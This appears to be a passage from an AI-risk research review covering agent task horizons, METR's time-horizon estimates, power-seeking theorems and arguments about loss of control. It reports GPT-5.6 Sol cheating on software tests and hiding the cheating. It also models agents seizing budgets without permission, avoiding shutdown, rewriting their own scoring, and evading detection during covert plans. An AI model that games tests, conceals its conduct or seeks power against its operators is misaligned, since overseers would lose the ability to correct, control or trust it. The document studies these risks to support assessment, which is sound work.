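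When the agent simply took the best-scoring link, its accuracy fell quickly as the paths got longer. Beam search helped a little, and look-ahead helped much more. The researchers also set traps, which were links that scored well at first but led to poor outcomes. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced the agent to take the right first step, and all failed when they forced it into the trap, so the first choice accounted for most of the difference between the methods.

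Wang and colleagues also proved that for any rule that scores only the next step and prefers one action to another, there is an environment where following the rule earns nothing while another route earns an arbitrarily large reward. Beam search has the same problem, however many routes it keeps. In some of these environments, looking ahead one step is enough to find the best route.

The proofs allow for scores that contain no information about the future. If the scores already reflected where each step would lead, taking the best next step would be fine. Today's reasoning models also probably don't choose by looking only at the next step. A model can compare several routes in its chain of thought, which amounts to look-ahead, and the strongest models in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison solved hard planning problems using only their own reasoning. The experiments with a small model support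 the narrower conclusion that an agent guided only by the next step tends to make early mistakes that it can't undo.

Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy is a planning method called FLARE, which simulates what would follow from each option, uses the outcomes to choose one action, and then plans again from the new position. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE frequently outperformed GPT-4o, a much stronger model, with ordinary reasoning. A better harness can therefore improve planning without changing the model, so an assessor who sees a model plan poorly with one harness can't rule out that it would plan well with another.

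### How errors add up

Carrying out a plan is partly a matter of avoiding slips. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find how many steps it can take before its chance of success falls to s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln p = ln s, and so:

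H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

A system that makes errors a tenth as often can complete tasks roughly ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues point out that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy can look like stagnation on a test of single steps, even though it makes much longer tasks possible.

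The formula holds only if every step has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents do correct mistakes, which lets them go further than the formula predicts. Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely, which has the opposite effect.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes had dropped below 50%. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell, so a small constant error rate could not fully explain the drop.

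To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. Even when that record contained no errors, the models did somewhat worse by turn 100, which suggests some trouble with the length of the text. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the later answers became, probably because language models learn to continue the text they are given, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Larger models handled the length better but were just as vulnerable to their own errors.

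Reasoning models largely avoided the problem. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. That is impressive for a model from 2025, but adding numbers from a list is much easier than deciding what to do on an unfamiliar computer, where there are many possible actions and some mistakes are hard to notice.

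### What goes wrong on longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues showed that execution can fail even when a system is given the whole plan, but not that this is the usual reason for failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied more realistic tasks and found a larger role for planning. The researchers built tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, then made them longer by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's failed attempts do not make a task longer.

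One study collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures became the main causes of failure. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. The length at which agents broke down varied between settings. An agent controlling a robot might move one cube reliably but fail completely at a sequence of three actions, while agents on websites could handle sequences of that length.

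The causes are less certain than the failures, because the researchers had a language model read the runs and label what went wrong. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on 40 runs, but the experts agreed less well with each other. The categories also overlap. An agent may make a bad plan because it has forgotten a constraint, and a better memory might fix this without improving its planning.

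Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does, but they consider it an open problem how much each contributes to an agent's ability on long tasks. They distinguish between the length of a task, the size of a model's context, and memory between steps or sessions. A harness can help a model with a short context complete a long task by summarising as it goes. One person classified all the papers, mostly by automatic rules, so the survey is more useful as an overview of the field than as a source of measurements.

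### METR's time horizons

METR calls its version of the task horizon a time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and running AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, METR then fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as follows:

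ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which P equals 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which P equals 0.8.

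Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR switched to a new suite of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

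METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. The estimate for the next model on the chart, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours. METR warns that its suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

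### Why a horizon says little about much longer tasks

The curve may be unreliable for predicting how an agent would do on a task far beyond its horizon. For example, someone might use it to estimate the chance that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, would complete a task that takes a person 40 hours. On METR's original suite, the model had a horizon of only 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

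1. At 27 minutes, the odds of success are 4 to 1. At 289 minutes, they are 1 to 1.
2. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling multiplies the odds by roughly two-thirds.
3. Going from 289 minutes to 40 hours takes about 3.05 more doublings, which brings the odds down to about 0.29 to 1.
4. Odds of 0.29 to 1 are a 22% chance of success.

The prediction of a 22% chance of success at a full working week is weak because it depends heavily on the choice of curve, though a chance that high would be worrying in many settings. If the agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, as in the formula for compounding errors, the same 289-minute horizon would give it about a 0.3% chance at 40 hours, about 70 times smaller than the 22% estimate.

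The constant-failure curve fits Opus 4.5 poorly even at shorter lengths. It would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, far above the estimate of 27 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes the wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The gap probably exists because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

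Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, while the simple model predicted about 60%. A 50% horizon therefore poorly predicts whether an agent will succeed at a particular task. An agent may fail every time at one day-long job and complete another reliably, so anyone assessing a specific danger should test agents on tasks that resemble it.

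The slope of the curve is also uncertain. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the curve's shape, they found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI systems. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The calculation above sets the slope using the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5, which lies inside this flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason in principle for longer tasks to follow the same line. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so a prediction for 40 hours goes beyond anything METR has measured.

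Some of the human times are estimates, since METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. The people it did time had little background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

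### When the agent cheats

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

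The horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts. The Decoder reports estimates ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, as one would expect if METR counted cheating as failure for the lowest estimate and as success for the highest. METR does not consider any of its estimates reliable, though it doubts that the model is far ahead of its rivals.

Runs in which the agent cheated are a nuisance to remove when measuring software skills, but they may be the most interesting ones for someone assessing danger, because the agent reached its goal in a way the designers had tried to prevent. Some of the cheating may have required planning only a step or two ahead. An assessor would learn more from reading these runs than from either estimate of the horizon.

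In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the rest of the paper's title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Managing something over a long period

METR's tasks end when the agent submits its work, but a business or a research programme has to keep going. *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Backlund and Petersson that Sinha and colleagues cite, tests whether an agent can keep running a simulated vending-machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is easy on its own, but the agent has to remember what it ordered and keep its prices in line with its costs over a very long run. Chen and colleagues call this ability coherence, meaning that an agent's actions stay consistent with one developing picture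 of its goal and plan. The test is also modestly relevant to power-seeking, because the agent has to accumulate money.

METR has tried a more open-ended test of sustained work, based on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to find further improvements, then calculated the budget at which people would have achieved the same gain. The AI system is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

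The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%. METR put the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. It is very unsure of that figure, but the result fits its earlier tests, in which agents often beat people at small, cheap tasks and fell behind as budgets grew. The human contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent doing this work has to notice when an idea is failing and drop it, a skill that running totals and block puzzles barely test.

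These models are no longer the newest. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the competition, to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

### Secrecy, opposition and the system's own goals

In all these tests, a researcher sets the goal and nobody tries to stop the agent from reaching it. METR notes that most jobs involve far more interaction with other people than its tasks do. A system that sought power over people would have to hide its plan from them or keep pursuing it after they found out.

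The formula for compounding errors gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error. If each step also carries a 1% chance that someone notices and stops the plan, that number falls to about 63. These numbers are invented, and a capable agent might act when nobody is watching or find a way to continue after discovery. But a plan that people oppose can be much harder to complete than an ordinary task of the same length, in which case a horizon measured on ordinary tasks will overstate the agent's chances.

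A benchmark score that counts forbidden methods as failures could also understate what a power-seeking agent can do, since the agent might use those methods. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide its cheating afterward, which is a small piece of evidence about secrecy. That evidence came from reading what the model did, and the horizon estimates don't capture it.

The tests provide even less information about a system's goals. METR's summary of its work on Opus 5.5 explicitly leaves aside the model's alignment. An agent's task horizon does not indicate its goal horizon. To learn the goal horizon, an assessor would have to watch what the agent does after it finishes the task, while its tools still work.

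## Working out how far ahead a system must look before power is worth seeking

Seeking power usually means giving something up now for a benefit later, so a system has a reason to do it only if it gives some weight to future outcomes. How far ahead it must look depends on how quickly and reliably it can get the power, and on how much it must give up to get it. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates this.

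### When a delay is worth it

Suppose an agent runs an online shop, cares only about the money it earns, and earns r dollars a day. It could instead stop selling for k days and work on taking over the owner's whole advertising budget without permission. It succeeds with probability q and then earns R dollars a day. If it fails, the owner switches it off and it earns nothing more. For each day of delay, the agent multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.9, a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today.

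Carrying on as before is worth r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r / (1 − γ). Going for the budget brings in nothing for k days and an expected qR a day after that, which is worth q × γ^k × R / (1 − γ). The factor 1 / (1 − γ) cancels, so power is worth seeking when:

q × γ^k × R > r

The table gives the longest delay, in whole days, that the agent would accept if power multiplied its earnings by ten (R = 10r).

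| Discount factor | Certain to succeed | 20% chance of success | 20% chance, and failure only returns it to its old earnings | Certain to succeed, and it keeps 90% of its earnings while it tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 42 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 68 | 102 | 448 |

An agent with a daily discount factor of 0.5 is very short-sighted, since it values a dollar received in a week at less than a cent today. It would still give up three days' earnings to gain power if success were certain. If the chance of success were 20%, it would seek power only if there were no delay.

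If the agent keeps 90% of its earnings during the attempt, it will accept roughly twice the delay. If it kept everything, the delay would not matter, and it would seek power whenever qR was greater than r, at any discount factor above zero. The size of the prize affects the acceptable delay less than the discount factor γ does. When success is certain, raising the prize from ten times the old earnings to a hundred times doubles the acceptable delay, while raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten.

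A discount factor also means little without the length of a step. At 0.99 per day, a dollar received in a month is worth about 74 cents today, but at 0.99 per minute, a dollar received in just an hour is worth about 55 cents now.

Some goals have a fixed cutoff instead of giving gradually less weight to later days. If the agent cares equally about each of the next T days and not at all about what follows, power is worth seeking when qR(T − k) is greater than rT. With R = 10r and a 20% chance of success, T must be more than twice k. An agent that cared only about this week's earnings would therefore have a reason to spend three days seeking power, but not ten, however large the gain. So the week-long training tasks that Rohin Shah expects would still leave room for some power-seeking during the task.

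The agent also has to recognize that gaining power would help it. If it evaluates only two steps ahead, it will miss a benefit that starts after twenty, however patient it is, unless it has learned to value the steps in between. An assessor therefore has to consider which kinds of power are within a system's reach. Copying a password out of an open file may take one step, while winning control of a company against opposition could take thousands and would probably fail.

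### What "most reward functions" means

The model simply assumes that power is useful, because R is larger than r. Whether this holds for most goals is a mathematical question that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, were the first to answer with a formal theory. (Shah is one of the co-authors.)

The researchers used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent's situation. The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible discounted total reward. They kept the environment fixed and asked what optimal policies would do as the reward function varied.

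In the main example, the agent starts at a fork. One action puts it in a shutdown state that it can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with two states, where it can stay in one or alternate between them. A third leads to a room on the right, where it can stay in either of two states. The agent can't return to the fork.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there. They adjust the average so that it ignores the starting state's reward and doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. For a very patient agent, the state on the left where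 it can stay falls between these, at 7/12.

Here, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the claim as oppose it. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can stay in state A or state B, and the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them. A patient agent avoids shutdown in the four where A or B gets the 3, and shuts down in the other two.

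The proofs rest on symmetry. If the right-hand room contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent can do on the left, then for any reward function that makes the left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that makes the right better. The reward functions that favour the left therefore can't outnumber those that favour the right. The argument doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like desire for control.

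### Which results need a patient agent

People sometimes cite these theorems as if they applied to any agent, but the results about shutdown assume an extremely patient one.

| Result | Discount factor | What the environment must be like |
|---|---|---|
| States with more options have more power, for most reward functions | Any | One state's options contain an exact copy of the other's, including their timing |
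| Keeping options open is optimal, for most reward functions | Any | As above, and the agent can reach the two sets of options only through the two actions compared |
| Agents end up in the larger set of long-run outcomes and avoid shutdown, for most reward functions | Exactly 1 | Only the long-run outcomes have to match |
| An action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so at a slightly lower γ | Close enough to 1 | As for the results at γ = 1 |

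At γ = 1, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so the rewards it collects before reaching a long-run outcome don't matter. This is why the theorem can cover a game like Pac-Man, in which dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. The last row extends only the claim about power to slightly less patient agents. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to show that avoiding shutdown is also usually optimal for these agents.

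The results for any discount factor are consistent with the shop example, where impatience protected the owner, because they require the options to match step for step. If the agent must walk through an added corridor to reach the right-hand room, the copy no longer lines up and the theorem doesn't apply. In effect, these results cover cases where having more options involves no extra delay. Even then, at γ = 0 the two rooms can be equally likely to be the best choice, because the agent considers only the next state's reward.

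Gaining more power can also be an indirect route to a goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because most goals don't need the extra options.

The paper's most worrying claim is that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else when γ is close to 1. The researchers acknowledge that this is a conjecture and that they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

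### From optimal agents to trained ones

No real system acts optimally in a complicated world, and developers do not pick its goals at random. Two later papers try to account for both facts.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), replace optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing some setting, such as which outcomes carry which rewards, reliably redirects its choices. Suppose a delivery company has one depot in the north and three in the south, and a faulty program always sends the van to the depot with the second-highest priority. The program chooses poorly, but it still sends the van south under three-quarters of the possible priority orders. Similarly, an agent that is far from optimal can still avoid shutdown under most settings if most of the outcomes that the settings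 can steer it towards require it to stay on.

The same paper strengthens the earlier result by Turner and colleagues, who had shown that in a small environment at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. It raises that bound to three-quarters for an agent that maximises its average reward. It also suggests that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately. Both figures are again for perfectly patient agents.

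This applies to training only if changing the reward function changes the goals a system learns in a similar way, which Turner and Tadepalli call speculation. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) state a related assumption and work out its consequences. Training rewards an agent only in the states it visits, so many different goals fit its training equally well. In the computer game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

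Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of these compatible goals at random. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can accept or avoid shutdown, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Since the rewards of the new states had no effect on training, one can rearrange them freely, and the counting argument applies again. If n of the new states are worth reaching and returning to, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

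The discount factor γ determines which states count towards n. A state counts if the agent's expected visits to it, discounted for delay, add up to more than one. A state that the agent can reach with certainty and then stay in counts if the agent can get there within 1 step at γ = 0.5, within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, and within 459 steps at γ = 0.99. A short-sighted agent therefore has fewer reasons to stay on, as in the shop example.

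The proof also relies on counting the reward for shutdown only once, while the other states can give reward repeatedly. Turner and colleagues instead let the shutdown state give reward at every later step. Krakovna and Kramar's argument, as written, would not apply to an agent that placed a continuing value on being off.

Of the stated assumptions, the hardest to accept is that the goal is chosen at random. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal was simple and had coincided with the right one throughout training. This shows that training can leave a system's goal undetermined, but not that the goal it ends up with is anything like a random draw. An assessor therefore shouldn't read the 90% as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

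### From useful to sought

The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this kind of objection furthest. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports the argument for catastrophe, and he thinks no theorem establishes it. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

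The shop example can include this. Suppose the agent would earn ten times as much with the owner's budget, but cares enough about the owner's wishes that taking the budget counts as a loss of 9.5r a day. It would then net 0.5r a day, which is less than it already gets, so no discount factor makes the attempt worthwhile. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general point in their work on AI and the destruction of humanity. They compare AI systems to countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to people elsewhere.

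Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an older theorem about this kind of trade-off in 2015. Their agent divides resources among regions of the universe. If it doesn't care about a region, it will take that region's resources whenever they are useful elsewhere. If it cares about the region up to some limit, it will still take them when the gain exceeds that limit. Thorstad replies that designers would presumably make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, in which case the theorem implies it would move resources towards them. How much a system cares about people is therefore an input to the theorem, and an assessor has to determine it separately.

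His complaint that the theorems concern shutdown and not world domination matters less to someone assessing a particular system, because an agent that resists being switched off is already a problem for the people running it, even if it resists only to finish a harmless task. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might fail to stop a dangerous plan, though it doesn't explain why the system would have one.

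*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sharpens the argument against counting. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in forever but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, shutdown was best in a third of cases. If eight Dreamland states replace shutdown, and all ten states, including A and B, have different rewards, a patient agent goes to Dreamland in eight cases out of ten.

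If agents would go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If they would stay away because they see that all its states amount to much the same thing, then counting states is not a good guide to what they would do. A defender of the theorems could answer that goals are mostly about the outside world, so differences between outside states matter to more goals than differences between dreams do. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what systems want, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such assumptions.

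He also argues that we can learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards. A man who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Under most rearrangements of his values, he would prefer one of the crimes, but he was never likely to have those values, and adding more possible crimes wouldn't make him more dangerous. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard.

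Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that today's language models understand morality too well to go badly wrong. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused. A written answer to an obviously monstrous proposal is weak evidence about what an agent would do with tools, a deadline and a less obvious temptation. A system can also know what people would object to without giving it much weight when it acts, a distinction Thorstad draws elsewhere.

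In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an agent's desires might be random and asks what rational choice alone would then favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and keeping options open. Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts these biases amount to dangerous power-seeking, because disempowering people can also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second bias is itself disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper, argues that rational agents have no need to preserve their goals at all.

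### How much power, and over what

Tarsney gives the main reply to Gallow and Thorstad. He agrees that the existing proofs fall short and offers more general ones. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power when this set is larger, and he defines "larger" in several ways.

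If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the other's in every direction, as extra money or computing power might allow, an agent that maximises expected value is practically certain to choose that position.

Gallow had warned that one can define power so that its usefulness is trivial, and Tarsney accepts that these results are elementary. But the results also imply that some agents will take risks for power. Suppose an agent expects a value of 0.5 from its present position and 0.6 from a more powerful one, and that a failed attempt to move up is worth 0. It should try if its chance of failure is below one in six.

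Real choices rarely offer more of everything, which makes it hard to predict what an agent will choose without knowing its goals. Tarsney's proof uses an example with four possible outcomes and two positions, neither of which is simply more powerful than the other. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because ruling out the disaster guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second position gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which improves its chances from 1/3 to 1/2.

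This difficulty disappears when power is absolute. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent can do better, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney's results are most informative about systems with a good chance of gaining such power. They may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can dominate and trying is risky.

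Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes and, as in the theorems for γ = 1, do not discount them. His results can still apply to a system with a short goal horizon if one counts only the outcomes it cares about. For a coding agent whose goal ends with its test score, being able to rewrite the scoring program is close to absolute power, and the agent may need only a few steps to gain that ability. Whether this endangers anyone depends on what else the same access allows and whether the agent has to get past people to obtain it. Tarsney notes that power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, everyone has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's control over the outcome depends at least partly on the others being unable to prevent it.

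## Checking for routes to loss of control that need no long plan

The online shop example showed that an impatient agent can have a reason to seek power if the power is close at hand and takes little effort to gain. Control over people in general looks distant and hard to gain. This is why the usual argument about loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, starts from systems with long-term goals. The first of five claims in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* is that people will likely build such systems, and the second is that these systems may be inclined to seek power.

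If loss of control requires long-term goals, an assessor who finds that a system's goals end with its current task can stop worrying about this danger, but the finding is only partly reassuring if there are other routes.

### The case that a takeover needs long-term goals

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that even a long-term AI system would probably not beat people assisted by good short-term systems. They still expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery within a few decades.

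A goal counts as long-term here if it requires planning on the scale of taking over the world, over long periods and among many people and other agents. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, while choosing shares to maximise next week's return is a short-term one. A system with short-term goals can still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

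On their account, loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true:

1. Someone will build a powerful AI system that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful.

The first hypothesis is not enough, because a long-term system would have to overcome future people who have short-term AI systems. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI systems. If the second hypothesis is false, the human-led firm can keep up. Similarly, people could use short-term systems to write provably secure software and to monitor other AI systems for signs of trouble.

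They doubt the second hypothesis mainly because the distant future is hard to predict, however clever the forecaster. A complex weather model beats simple rules of thumb over a few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Elaborate strategies that depend on how thousands of people will react should run into a similar limit. People may also be able to use the solutions a long-term system finds, since checking a solution is often easier than finding it.

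Barak and Edelman also expected training to favour short-term systems. If developers reward a system only at the end of a long task, and each step carries some risk of a dead end, most attempts earn nothing and teach the system little. With a 1% risk per step, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only 0.004% get through 1,000. Developers would therefore train powerful systems on short objectives, and most of a system's abilities would date from this training. (They compare a trillion tokens of training text to five million years of a worker's reading, though their own figures give about 500,000.)

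Barak and Edelman argue that a system rewarded separately for each task during training should keep short-term goals. Their example is an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Suppose that, once in use, it also writes the tests for its own later work. It could write one faulty test, accept a bad score on it, and then score well on everything that follows. They argue that it wouldn't, because training never rewarded it for sacrificing its score on one task to do better on the next. Similarly, GPT-3 could make its text easier to predict by repeating one word endlessly, after a few unlikely repetitions at the start, but it doesn't do this.

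### How well the case has held up

The argument about training has weakened the most. In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but developers now rely on it heavily to train agents. Barak and Edelman attributed its success in games partly to a program's ability to return to an earlier position and try a different move. Software tasks allow similar retries, since a developer can restore a test computer to its starting state as often as necessary. But nobody can reset a company or an election campaign, so reinforcement learning remains difficult for the kind of planning that a takeover would probably involve.

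They cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

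This is weak evidence, because boards look for many qualities at once. If they chose the top 0.1% of candidates on the sum of ten independent, equally important qualities, the winners would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, even though all ten mattered. In the same Swedish data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms listed to 0.85 in the largest. Figures about people also can't show what a planner far outside the human range would achieve.

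The point about prediction is stronger, but it mostly counts against detailed schemes. A system that can't foresee which opportunities will arise can still collect money, computing power and access, which will be useful in most of them. This takes only ordinary planning ability, if the system's goals extend far enough into the future to make saving up worthwhile. People with AI assistants could do the same, and others might trust them more readily, so this doesn't establish the second hypothesis. But it does mean that a system with long-term goals could be dangerous without being exceptionally good at planning.

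### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith, who takes loss of control much more seriously, also treats long-term goals as central. In a February 2025 essay, he sorts the conditions for power-seeking into agency, motivation and incentives.

The conditions on agency require more than an ability to plan. Planning has to drive the behaviour in question, and the system has to stick to its plan long enough to carry it out. It also has to consider a plan that involves "going rogue", meaning seeking power in ways its designers did not intend.

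To be motivated to seek power, the system has to care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to gain the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but may not have time. Carlsmith expects the most worrying forms of power-seeking to take a fair amount of patience, and by default he means goals that extend more than about a month ahead. This is a much shorter horizon than the years or decades that Barak and Edelman describe.

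Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI risk, including himself in 2021, have paid too little attention to incentives. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her present job. One can write this as a condition:

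p × (V − C) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is her estimate of her chance of success, V is the value of the prize to her, C is how much she dislikes what she must do to get it, F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of carrying on as normal. With invented values of V = 100, C = 20, F = 30 and S = 10, she should try only if p is above about 36%.

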